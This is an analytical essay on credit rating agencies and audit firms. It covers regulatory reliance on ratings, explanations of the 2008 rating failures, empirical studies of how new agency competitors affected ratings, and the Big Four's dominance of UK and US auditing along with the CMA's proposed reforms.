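The Congressional Research Service describes one example, the SEC's net capital rule. The rule requires securities dealers to deduct part of the value of each security they hold when they calculate how much capital they have to absorb losses. From 1975 until after the financial crisis, the deduction was smaller for securities that a recognised agency rated investment grade.

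Suppose the deduction is 5 percent for investment-grade bonds and 15 percent for junk, and a dealer holds $10 million of the furniture maker's bonds. An investment-grade rating cuts the deduction from $1.5 million to $500,000, so the dealer needs $1 million less of its owners' money. If that money costs six percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the rating saves the dealer $60,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of the holding. The dealer can therefore accept 0.6 percentage points less interest on the bonds, even if its own analysts think the rating is worthless. If every buyer did the same, the company would save $1.8 million a year in interest on its $300 million bond, for a rating fee of about $150,000.

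Other rules prohibited some purchases outright. A 1989 law barred savings and loan associations from buying junk bonds, and money market funds had to invest in rated debt. By some counts, more than 100 state laws referred to ratings from recognised agencies.

Partnoy quotes a 1995 speech in which Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, blamed regulators' use of ratings for a "chronic sickness" in the business. His complaint carries some weight because Moody's profited from the rules he was criticizing.

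### The attempt to remove ratings from federal rules

White (2009) told the Senate that regulation had given the rating agencies' judgments the force of law, and recommended that regulators stop relying on them. Congress largely agreed, and Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards.

Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, examined how far regulators had obeyed the requirement to remove reliance on credit ratings from their rules. He thought the bank regulators had done best. A bank must now determine for itself that a borrower is unlikely to default, and it may use ratings as only one source of evidence. The SEC also dropped a rule that money market funds keep 97 percent of their securities in the top short-term rating category. A fund's board must instead decide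 that each security carries minimal credit risk, although the fund must still disclose some ratings.

Many other references remained in 2017:

- Federal laws on highway and water projects still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies for some loans.
- The Federal Communications Commission had put a BBB-minus threshold into a new rule in 2016.
- State laws and the international Basel rules on bank capital lay outside the order, and many of them still relied on ratings.
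- Many investors had written ratings into their own policies. In late 2015 CalPERS, California's public pension fund, restricted its approved agencies to Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

The agencies' business did not suffer. Moody's had an operating margin of 42 percent in 2015, and its shares rose about 355 percent between the signing of the Act and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose about 112 percent. Partnoy concluded that reliance on ratings is "sticky", because investors who have built their procedures around ratings find it costly to stop using them.

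Habit may well partly explain this, but CalPERS chose to rely on ratings more heavily five years after Congress had tried to reduce their role. If ratings were valuable only as licences, investors who were free to ignore them should gradually have done so. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had similarly told the Senate committee in written answers in 2008 that many investors who demanded ratings were not subject to rules that used them. He accepted that the rules might make investors less critical, but said his staff had no evidence that they made agencies less careful. Cox was not neutral, because the SEC had written some of those rules.

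### Testing the licence theory

The collapse of the mortgage market is a better test, because investors lost faith in the ratings while the rules were still in force. Senator Dodd told the hearing that banks had sold $230 billion of commercial mortgage securities in 2007 but only $5 billion in 2008 up to late April. Coffee himself said the agencies would earn no fees from such deals until they were credible again. Investors may have feared the loans more than they distrusted the ratings, but the agencies' licence did not keep them buying. A licence can protect an agency after some loss of reputation, but probably not after a nearly total one.

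The theory also doesn't easily explain why the agencies did so much worse with mortgage securities than with corporate bonds. The same kinds of rules covered both, yet few highly rated companies defaulted. Partnoy discounts the corporate record because, he says, anyone with a financial data subscription and a basic knowledge of accounts could produce ratings that correlate with defaults. Even if he is right, something other than the licence must explain the difference.

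A licence does not by itself make an agency lenient. In Partnoy's example, the meat company gains from approving filler because sellers will pay for the grade. A single approved agency could turn down every weak security and still have customers, since issuers would have nowhere else to go. Licences explain why issuers wanted high grades and why inaccuracy did the agencies so little harm. They explain why the agencies gave those grades so freely only if issuers could also choose among agencies.

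### Whether licences explain audit failures

Listed companies must have their accounts audited, so audit opinions carry a regulatory licence too. This helps explain why a scandal does not shrink the audit industry. The companies that left Andersen in 2002 had to hire one of its rivals. Even if investors lost faith in all the large firms at once, the legal requirement would still bring those firms clients.

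The licence protected the industry but not Andersen, which stopped auditing public companies within nine months of Enron's bankruptcy. The rating agencies had also misjudged Enron, but their revenue doubled over the next five years. Coffee attributes such differences to the real liability that auditors face, whereas no rating agency had ever been held liable to investors. Auditors can therefore lose a great deal from a bad opinion even though the law guarantees demand for their work.

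The legal requirement also does little to explain why some audits fail and others don't, because it had applied to careful and careless audits alike since the 1930s. At Andersen, Carl Bass and the Houston team worked under the same law but disagreed about Enron's accounts. The Houston team had a client to keep and Andersen's own advice to defend, which explains its leniency much better than the legal requirement does.

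### The agencies' case for honest error

At the Senate hearing, the agencies said they had misjudged the housing market along with everyone else. Fitch's chief executive, Stephen Joynt, said his firm knew that subprime loans were weak and had required large cushions against losses, but had not foreseen how far and fast the housing market would fall or how borrowers' behaviour would change. Claire Robinson of Moody's blamed an "unprecedented confluence of factors", including lax lending, false loan applications, falling prices and a shortage of credit for refinancing. Vickie Tillman of S&P pointed out that less than 0.2 percent of the US mortgage securities S&P had rated since 2005 had defaulted, although in April 2008 it was too early to take much comfort from that.

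The best evidence for this defence comes from firms that were risking their own money. Cox noted that many of the institutions hurt in the crisis had spent heavily on their own risk assessment, but that in some cases it failed to protect them. Their analysts were not competing for rating fees, yet they also misjudged the securities.

Shared error also explains why the agencies did not correct one another. They received loan data from the same banks, did not verify it, and relied on a history of mostly rising house prices. Arturo Cifuentes, an investment banker who had once rated CDOs, told the committee that the agencies "all got it wrong at the same time", though he did not think they had coordinated. But he called the defence based on the housing market "a little bit circular", because the agencies' own ratings had allowed banks to put bad mortgages into CDOs. He argued that the damage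 would have been smaller if the agencies had refused to give those ratings.

### Whether any agency could have justified AAA

In *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, the mathematician Pollanen (2026) makes the stronger claim that the agencies very likely lacked the information to justify AAA grades for the CDOs of 2005 to 2007, however honest or skilled they were.

The argument treats a AAA rating as a prediction that a security is sound, meaning that it will go five years without a downgrade to junk. An agency's *discrimination* is the percentage of sound securities it rates AAA divided by the percentage of unsound securities it rates AAA. An agency that gives AAA to 80 percent of sound securities and 2 percent of unsound ones has a discrimination of 40.

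*Required discrimination* is the ratio an agency needs if its AAA grades are to be as reliable as it promises. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

*required discrimination = r ÷ (1 − r) × (1 − b) ÷ b*

Here *r* is the share of AAA securities that should survive, and *b* is the share of all candidates that are sound. Pollanen sets *r* at 99.99 percent.

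Pollanen assumes that 99 percent of companies seeking a AAA rating are sound, so 100 out of 10,000 candidates are unsound. An agency that passes all 9,900 sound companies can pass only about one of the 100 unsound ones, so it needs a discrimination of about 100. For CDOs, Pollanen assumes that half of the candidates were sound, so 10,000 out of 20,000 are unsound. The agency can again pass only one of the unsound candidates, so it needs a discrimination of about 10,000.

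*Available discrimination* is the highest ratio any method could reach with the evidence that existed at the time. If the most reassuring evidence is 100 times as common among sound securities as among unsound ones, no model can achieve a ratio above 100. Pollanen did not measure this limit directly but, judging from published models of credit risk, puts it at 50 to 100 for CDOs and assumes 300 or more for companies. On these figures, AAA is achievable for companies, but the CDO ratings fell short by a factor of at least 100.

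The result depends heavily on how reliable a AAA rating should be. The table applies the formula to Pollanen's target and to two lower ones. The 99.9 percent target matches Moody's historical record for AAA companies, and the 99.66 percent target matches S&P's.

| Share of AAA securities that should survive | Required for companies (99% sound) | Required for CDOs (50% sound) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 101 | 9,999 |
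| 99.9% | 10 | 999 |
| 99.66% | 3 | 293 |
| Available (Pollanen's estimate) | 300 or more | 50 to 100 |

Even at the lowest target, CDOs needed about three to six times as much discrimination as was available. The case against the ratings therefore still holds under a more lenient standard, but it is much less clear that meeting that standard was impossible.

The assumption that half of the CDOs were sound also relies on hindsight. An analyst in 2005 who expected house prices to keep rising might have put the share at 99 percent, which would have cut the discrimination required for CDOs to about 100, roughly the top of Pollanen's range for the discrimination available. But the argument does not depend on hindsight. If a nationwide fall in house prices would ruin most senior CDO tranches, as in the earlier example of correlated defaults, then 99.99 percent reliability requires the chance of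 such a fall within five years to be below about one in 10,000. A few decades of mostly rising prices could not show that the chance was that low.

However, the agencies could have changed both sides of the comparison. Pollanen accepts that a larger cushion against losses can raise available discrimination, and the agencies decided how large a cushion to require. They could also have asked for better evidence. Coffee told the senators that banks hired outside firms to sample the loans, and that in 2006 and 2007 these firms found that 30 to 50 percent fell outside normal lending criteria. He thought the agencies would have withheld investment-grade ratings if they had seen such reports. An agency can also decline to give a grade it cannot support. By the time of the hearing, Fitch had stopped rating new CDOs until it could update its models.

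Lack of information also cannot explain the scale of the failure. If an agency had been 100 times as likely to give AAA to a sound CDO security as to an unsound one, about 99 percent of its AAA-rated CDO securities would have survived with half of the candidates sound, and about 92 percent with only a tenth sound. More than 80 percent of the AAA-rated CDO securities from 2006 and 2007 fell to junk. An agency could have reached that ratio only by being very strict, and the agencies were giving AAA ratings to large numbers of securities.

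### What shared error leaves unexplained

An honest mistake about house prices would explain why the agencies' models were too optimistic, but not why analysts at one agency departed from its model mainly in the client's favour, as Griffin and Tang found. Nor does it explain why, when S&P and Moody's reached different results, the stricter agency adjusted its result towards the more generous one.

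But those adjustments were probably the smaller part of the problem. The agency's model supported AAA for well over half of the average CDO, so analysts who followed it exactly would still have given AAA to a great deal of bad debt.

The errors in the models were also partly due to the agencies' incentives. Lynch discusses poor modelling and lack of diligence separately from bias towards issuers, but argues that payment by issuers made the carelessness worse. S&P's delays in adopting stricter models fit that view, since a better model could have lost it business. But an honest rival with the same unchecked loan data and house price history might still have made much the same mistake.

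## What happened when new rating agencies entered the market

Several rating markets have gained a serious new competitor since the late 1980s, so researchers could see whether the established agencies became more careful or more lenient. In the corporate bond market, the new competitor was Fitch.

### Fitch becomes a third large agency

Fitch stayed far smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in rating banks, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

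Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew by different amounts. In real estate, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006. In air, water and road transport, it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. If competition affects ratings, Moody's and S&P should have changed their real estate ratings more than their transport ratings. Becker and Milbourn therefore measured competition by Fitch's share of ratings in each industry and year. In most tests, they adjusted for year and industry so that neither a nationwide trend nor a permanent difference between industries could produce the result. They examined only Moody's and S&P ratings of corporate bonds.

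Grades rose where Fitch's market share grew. When its share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the average company's grade was 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to one company in five moving up a notch. Adjusting for each company's finances and lasting differences between companies reduced this to about one in nine, and for individual bonds the figure was about one in 17. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which care most about their grades.

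Ratings also became less informative. Investors demand higher yields on riskier bonds, so an informative rating should track the yield. In about 110,000 bond trades, the link between ratings and yields was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile than where it was at the 25th.

Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch had 13 percent of the ratings, companies that S&P rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had 31 percent, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

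Those two figures probably exaggerate the change. They are not adjusted for year or industry, and the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults, about 40 of them by investment-grade companies. Becker and Milbourn's coefficients imply that the default rate rose from roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent for investment-grade companies but fell from about 2.4 to 1.0 percent for junk companies. Inflated grades would have raised the junk default rate, because the best junk companies would have moved up to investment grade and left the riskier ones behind. Part of the change therefore probably reflects the calm years of the mid-2000s, when Fitch's share happened to be highest. After adjustments for year, industry and company finances, the power of the grades to predict default still fell by almost two-thirds. When Becker and Milbourn also let the link between grades and defaults vary by year and industry,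 the estimated effect was about half as large and only weakly significant.

Rating shopping cannot easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer could not suppress a rating it disliked. Becker and Milbourn preferred the explanation that a third competitor reduced the future profits that give an agency reason to protect its reputation.

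Fitch had a reason to be generous, at least from July 2005, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers changed how it sorted bonds into its investment-grade and junk indexes. Lehman had used the lower of the Moody's and S&P grades, but it switched to the middle of three grades, counting Fitch's. Suppose the furniture maker has a BBB-minus from S&P and a BB-plus from Moody's. Its bond was junk under the old rule, but a BBB-minus from Fitch would now make it investment grade, while a harsh grade would leave it as junk. Fitch could win the company's business by being lenient but had nothing to gain from being strict. On average, Fitch graded the same bonds about 0.2 notches higher than its rivals did. However, Becker and Milbourn note that other researchers did not find Fitch especially generous at the boundary with junk.

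### Whether Fitch caused the change

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might have driven both its growth and the higher grades. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities. Fitch had not grown faster in industries where borrowing or profits were rising. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, so it had not moved into industries that were harder to judge. Moody's and S&P also tended to give slightly lower grades to bonds Fitch rated than to similar bonds, which suggests Fitch was not seeking out highly rated debt. The estimated effect grew when Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its 1995 position, although they warned against relying on the size of that estimate.

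None of these tests rules out an unmeasured change within an industry. Suppose large retailers become safer than their accounts suggest. Moody's and S&P would raise their grades, and the retailers, more confident of a good result, would ask Fitch for a rating as well. Grades and Fitch's share would rise together even though neither affected the other. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market and controlled for unobserved industry effects. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition had not inflated ratings. Their result casts doubt on the finding that most directly suggested agencies were pleasing issuers, but it does not by itself explain why grades became less informative about yields and defaults.

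Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the dispute. In 2007 the SEC recognised the Japan Credit Rating Agency, a local rival of S&P. According to a study summarised by HKUST (2023), S&P's grades for Japanese companies then rose relative to its grades in other countries. This supports Becker and Milbourn without depending on Fitch's choice of industries, but the financial crisis followed so closely that other differences between countries may have contributed to the rise. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher grades after Fitch gained market share but lower grades after DBRS, a Canadian agency, gained share, even though DBRS itself seemed relatively lenient.

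The claim that Fitch made corporate ratings worse is therefore plausible but unproven. None of this evidence suggests that Fitch improved them, which is what Congress expected more competition to do.

### S&P as the stricter newcomer

Insurance companies also need ratings, because a policy is worth little if the insurer cannot pay claims. For decades, A.M. Best was the only agency in this market. S&P entered in the late 1980s. It had full ratings on 25 American property and liability insurers in 1992 and on more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

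Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the SEC in 2002 that new agencies had historically tried to attract issuers with higher ratings. But in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P was stricter than A.M. Best when it entered the market for insurer ratings. They used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and S&P required a lower chance than A.M. Best did for a similar grade.

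Their explanation starts from the fact that a grade lumps together companies of different quality. Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to four insurers whose yearly chances of failure are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 percent. Customers who see only the grade treat each one as having the average chance, 0.5 percent. S&P then offers its own A, but only to insurers below 0.5 percent. The two safest insurers qualify, and customers who see both grades put their average chance of failure at 0.3 percent. The second grade is worth paying for if it lets those insurers charge more for their policies. If S&P had offered an A to all four, customers would have learned nothing new, and no insurer would have had a reason to buy the grade.

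The insurers that bought a second rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. Doherty and colleagues used a statistical correction to separate this self-selection from the difference in the agencies' standards, and found that both were present. They also report that A.M. Best responded to S&P's arrival by disclosing more information.

Insurers chose and paid S&P, the newcomer, yet its standards were stricter than A.M. Best's, so payment by the rated company doesn't always produce leniency. S&P's rating usually supplemented an existing one, because A.M. Best still covered about 95 percent of insurers in 2000. Businesses that buy insurance usually insist on a highly rated insurer, and their brokers often refuse to recommend one that A.M. Best grades below A-minus. A safe insurer could therefore expect some customers to notice a second rating from a stricter agency. Households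 buying car or home insurance are less attentive to ratings, partly because state guarantee funds protect them if the insurer fails.

### A rival that issuers did not hire

Egan-Jones, the small agency run by Sean Egan, sold its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014).

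A rival like Egan-Jones makes S&P's leniency more likely to be exposed, because investors notice when Egan-Jones downgrades a company before S&P does. But unlike Fitch, it hardly increases S&P's gain from leniency, because Egan-Jones worked for investors and a company annoyed with S&P could not take its fee there.

Xia's result has other possible explanations. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked those whose finances were changing, which S&P would have watched more closely anyway. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* also reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, especially where agencies paid by issuers tended to inflate their ratings. S&P's ratings may therefore have improved partly because companies disclosed more. Investors would have benefited either way, but in that case Egan-Jones's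 coverage disciplined the companies as well as S&P.

A less accurate rating agency can apparently still keep a stronger rival alert if it changes its ratings sooner and is paid by different customers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's corporate ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. But Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often than the agencies paid by issuers.

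Investors who pay for ratings do not always want accurate ones. Egan-Jones's ratings help determine how much capital American insurers must hold, so an insurer gains from a bond that pays high interest but has a good rating. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) describes evidence that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and that this tendency was stronger for the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy.

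### Newcomers in commercial mortgages

Commercial mortgage securities are built from loans on property such as offices, shops and hotels. After 2008, newer agencies such as DBRS and Kroll competed with the big three to rate them. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation* models how banks hire these agencies as a kind of auction. The bank asks each agency how large a cushion against losses it would require for the AAA tranche. It then hires some of the agencies and builds the deal to satisfy the strictest one it hired.

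Suppose three agencies ask for cushions of 18, 20 and 24 percent, and the bank wants two ratings. It hires the first two and builds a 20 percent cushion. The agency that asked for 24 percent gets no fee. If a fourth agency enters and asks for 17 percent, the bank hires it along with the one that asked for 18, and the cushion falls to 18 percent. On a $1 billion deal, that lets the bank sell another $20 million of debt as AAA. Entry has lowered the standard even though none of the original agencies changed the cushion it asked for. An agency that wants more work must then ask for a smaller one.

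Investors described a similar pattern in ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017). Around 2013 and 2014, when Moody's demanded more protection in the riskiest property bonds, banks hired agencies with easier requirements instead. Investors complained at the time that DBRS and Kroll were too generous.

Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied the newcomers in structured finance more systematically. They found that the newcomers gave higher ratings than the incumbents, particularly to interest-only tranches, which pay only the interest left over after other investors have received theirs. The newcomers were more generous even though the incumbents had very poor reputations after the crisis and a newcomer might have hoped to win business by being stricter. Flynn and Ghent also found what they call suggestive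 evidence that the incumbents became more generous as the newcomers' market share grew.

S&P's return to part of this market shows what an agency does when it needs customers. In July 2011, S&P discovered, after investors asked questions, that it had been using conflicting methods to rate "fusion" deals, which combine a few large property loans with many small ones. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. The deal fell through, issuers and investors were furious, and no bank hired S&P to rate a fusion deal for more than a year. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria, which some investors called lenient, and banks began to hire it again.

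Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, compared S&P's grades with Moody's and Fitch's grades for the same tranches. From January 2008 to July 2011, S&P never disagreed with them on fusion deals, a type of commercial mortgage security. After S&P returned to rating these deals, its grades averaged about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs. On tranches that at least one agency rated below AAA, the difference was between a fifth and a quarter of a notch. The difference appeared in large deals and in deals from the most active issuers, where S&P had most to gain. In other commercial mortgage securities, where S&P had not lost its clients, its grades did not change relative to its rivals'. S&P regained some but not all of its lost market share.

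A tenth of a notch is a small concession, roughly the same as rating one tranche in ten a notch higher. None of the deals after July 2011 had defaulted when Baghai and Becker wrote, so they could not show that S&P was wrong and its rivals right. Banks would also have hired S&P mainly where its view was favourable, which could explain some of the gap. In the published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), Baghai and Becker still say only that S&P's recovery "coincided" with its easier standards. They acknowledge in the earlier paper that S&P may also have cut its prices.

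### When strictness wins business

S&P was the strict newcomer in insurance and the lenient one in fusion deals, so the firm's character can't explain the difference. In both markets the party being judged chose the agency. An insurer that is safer than others with the same grade can't easily prove it, so it may want a stricter agency to rate it. A bank that has sized its tranche to just meet the standard for its grade has no reason to pay for a stricter opinion.

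Car inspections offer a useful comparison, because a car owner who wants a pass has even less reason than a bond issuer to value strictness. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Where rules limited price competition, newcomers used leniency to enter the market. Neighbourhoods with many facilities may have cleaner cars, which could account for some of the higher pass rate, but would not explain why facilities with rivals close by lost more customers after failing their cars.

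A strict newcomer can therefore win business when the people who rely on its judgments choose it themselves and want accuracy, as many of Egan-Jones's subscribers presumably did. It can also win business when the party being judged does the choosing, if that party's customers notice the stricter standard and reward it, as some insurance buyers did. Neither condition held for emissions tests, where a false pass harms everyone who breathes the air. In commercial mortgages, investors complained about lenient ratings but still bought enough of the securities that banks kept hiring lenient agencies.

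Baghai and Becker suggest that the difference between insurance and corporate bonds may also come from the number of agencies already in each market. S&P challenged a single agency in insurance, while Fitch challenged two in bonds, and perhaps adding a second agency improves ratings while adding a third makes them worse. That may explain part of the difference, but it does not fit the case of Egan-Jones, because S&P's ratings improved after Egan-Jones entered a market that already had several agencies.

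## Whether four large audit firms are too few

The audit industry lost competitors while the rating agencies gained them. Eight large international firms dominated auditing in the mid-1980s. Mergers reduced them to six in 1989 and five in 1998, and Arthur Andersen's collapse left four in 2002, according to *Audit Market Competition and Audit Quality*. No other firm has since grown large enough to join them.

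If competition keeps auditors honest, losing half the large firms should have done harm, and governments should try to reverse it. But if competition mainly helps clients find an accommodating auditor, having fewer firms to choose from gives clients less power over their auditors.

### What the market shares measure

The Big Four's share of the market ranges from about half to nearly all of it, depending on which companies one includes and whether one counts audits or fees. The table's British figures for 2024 come from *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors. The 2026 figures come from Bloomberg Tax's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026) for Britain and Jenkins's *Who Audits Public Companies?* (2026) for the United States. The FTSE 100 and FTSE 350 are the 100 and 350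 largest companies on London's main market. Public-interest entities are mostly listed companies, banks and insurers.

| Market | What is counted | Big Four share |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 350, 2024 | Fees | 98% |
| FTSE 100, May 2026 | Companies | 97% |
| UK public-interest entities, 2024 | Fees | 91% |
| Largest US listed companies, 2026 | Companies | about 90% |
| FTSE 350, 2024 | Companies | 87% |
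| UK public-interest entities, 2024 | Audits | 60% |
| All US registered companies except cash shells, 2026 | Companies | 51% |

The Big Four's share of fees is higher than their share of audits because they have the largest clients. In the FTSE 350 they did 87 percent of the audits and earned 98 percent of the fees, so their average fee was roughly seven times that of smaller firms. The ten largest fees made up 31 percent of the total.

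The Big Four have also chosen to give up many small clients. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026) reports that they lost more than half of their British listed clients over 20 years, while the market value of the companies they audited more than doubled. *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes an intentional retreat from AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Mid-sized firms took over much of this work. Their number of clients in the FTSE 250, the tier below the FTSE 100, rose from nine in 2016 to 43 in 2026, and BDO had 24 of those.

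The FRC (2025) said its initiatives had helped the smaller firms grow. Vipul Sheth of Advancetrack told the journalist Richard Crump that the growth was due more to the Big Four withdrawing from some audits. Data on auditor changes support Sheth's view, at least for large companies. In 2024, all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditors moved from one Big Four firm to another.

### How a company runs out of auditors

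Concentration became a political issue in Britain after the construction company Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018. KPMG had audited Carillion for all 19 years of its existence. It signed a clean opinion in March 2017, and four months later Carillion wrote down its contracts by £845 million. Two parliamentary committees found that the other three large firms had also worked for Carillion. Deloitte was its internal auditor, EY advised on its rescue, and PwC advised its pension schemes.

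A company that has ties to all four firms may struggle to find a new auditor. Under rules that came from the European Union, a British listed company must invite bids for its audit at least every ten years and change auditors at least every 20. The rules also bar its auditor from selling it certain other services, such as tax advice and valuations.

Suppose a large British insurer must replace PwC after 20 years as its auditor. Deloitte values some of the insurer's assets and EY advises it on tax, so neither can take the audit without giving up that work. If both prefer to keep their current work, only KPMG is left. The insurer's audit committee must put at least two candidates to the board, so it would have to persuade Deloitte or EY to give up its other work or invite a smaller firm that it may not think capable.

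The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, examined 250 FTSE 350 audits that companies had put out to tender since 2013 in its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019). Fewer than three firms bid in about a quarter of them. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the firms left some bids out of the data they gave the CMA. When one of the Big Four turned down an invitation, it cited existing non-audit work about 57 percent of the time. The rules that make auditors more independent of their clients therefore also leave those clients with fewer auditors to choose from.

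Most companies told the CMA they had enough choice, and an audit firm can often wind down its other work for a company if it has time. But smaller firms bid in fewer than a fifth of the tenders and won about one in ten of their bids, against roughly three in ten for the Big Four. Companies ruled them out for lack of experience with large clients, which the firms could gain only by winning such clients. Grant Thornton, one of the largest of these firms, stopped bidding for FTSE 350 audits in 2018. Some of the companies' reluctance may come from exaggerated fears that investors will object. When the pub company JD Wetherspoon replaced PwC with Grant Thornton, it wrote to its largest shareholders to explain, and none of them replied. But the CMA heard of at least one case in which investors intervened to block a smaller firm.

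The CMA also worried that a large firm could do poor work without losing business. In three successive years of inspections, ending in 2017/18, the FRC judged 50 to 65 percent of KPMG's FTSE 350 audits to be good or to need only limited improvement. The other three firms each scored about 80 to 90 percent. Yet KPMG's share of FTSE 350 audit fees had stayed around 20 percent since 2011, and rose to 25 percent in 2018.

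The CMA thought KPMG would have faced a much greater risk of losing clients if companies had had more auditors to choose from. That is plausible for companies with only one or two other firms available. But most had three bidders, and those that wanted an auditor with better grades than KPMG could usually have found one. Apparently many companies did not give much weight to the inspectors' grades, and a fifth large firm would not have changed that.

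### Whether a regulator can afford to lose a firm

If KPMG failed, the insurer in the example would have no large firm left to hire. The CMA did not think a market with three large auditors could last under the current rules on rotation and conflicts. A regulator that agrees may hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy one of the four, and the firms may take more risks if they expect such leniency.

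There is little evidence that authorities go easy on large audit firms for fear that one will collapse. In 2005 KPMG's American firm escaped prosecution over illegal tax shelters by paying about $0.5 billion and accepting an outside monitor. The agreement spared KPMG the kind of indictment that had driven clients away from Andersen, but prosecutors make similar deals in industries with many more firms. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no sign that fear of a collapse had held back the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC's fines had come to less than 0.5 percent of a firm's annual British revenue, so it could have raised them substantially without endangering any firm. The CMA thought such fears could grow, for example if penalties became heavier.

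A regulator also can't guarantee that all four will survive. In 2002 the insurer Equitable Life sued EY for more than £2 billion, which exceeded what EY's insurance would have covered. EY told the CMA that attracting new staff, especially partners, had been extremely difficult until Equitable Life dropped the claim in 2005.

EY later survived one of the worst audit failures in Europe. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In 2023 the German audit regulator barred EY's German firm from taking on new public-interest clients for two years but let it keep its existing ones. Such a penalty reduces a firm's business without forcing hundreds of companies to find a new auditor at once.

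A competing audit firm did help expose Wirecard. After newspaper reports of fraud, the company's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of Wirecard's revenue. But KPMG had no right to examine the books until Wirecard hired it, and the board did that only under pressure from the press.

### What Britain tried

The CMA made four recommendations in April 2019:

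- The regulator should supervise the audit committees that choose auditors, to make sure they put quality first.
- Most FTSE 350 companies should have two auditors working jointly, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. The largest and most complex companies would be exempt at first, as would any company that chose a smaller firm as its only auditor.
- The Big Four should run their audit and consulting businesses separately.
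- The regulator should review progress after five years.

To address smaller firms' inexperience, the CMA proposed joint audits, in which a smaller firm would learn to audit a large company by working alongside one of the Big Four and could later bid for such work alone. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019) notes that both firms would be liable for the result. That gives each a reason to check the other's work, but it also exposes the smaller firm to lawsuits it may not be able to afford. Crowe, a mid-sized firm, told the CMA that the risk of litigation was already one of the main things keeping firms like it away from large clients.

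The CMA proposed that each firm's audit practice have its own chief executive, board and accounts but remain part of the same firm. If this did not work, the CMA would reconsider a full break-up.

The government's business department, BEIS, consulted on the proposals in July 2019. It later favoured a milder version of joint audit, in which a smaller firm would audit only part of a large group. Neither version became law. By February 2026, Crump reports, the government had shelved the main reforms, including a new, more powerful regulator, to reduce the burden on business. The FRC still has no specific powers over competition. The Big Four did separate their audit and consulting businesses, because the FRC, without waiting for legislation, pressed them to.

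British audits have nevertheless improved, at least by the FRC's grades. In its 2024/25 inspections, it judged about 86 percent of the largest firms' audits to be good or in need of only limited improvement. The head of a research centre on auditing, quoted in *FRC's latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA* (Umesh, 2026), saw the next year's results as a levelling off. The Big Four's share of FTSE 350 fees hardly changed, from about 99 percent in 2017 to 98 percent in 2024, so new competitors for the largest audits cannot explain much of the improvement. Closer inspection, more investment by the firms and the separation of auditing from consulting are likelier causes, though no one has shown how much each contributed.

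Moving work to smaller firms might also temporarily lower audit quality. The FRC reports a continuing gap in quality between the largest firms and the others that audit public-interest entities. The CMA cites American studies in which Big Four auditors were more likely than others to warn that a distressed client might fail, and were wrong less often. This fits DeAngelo's argument that a firm with more clients has more to lose from a poor audit, but it may also be because the Big Four can afford better staff and technology.

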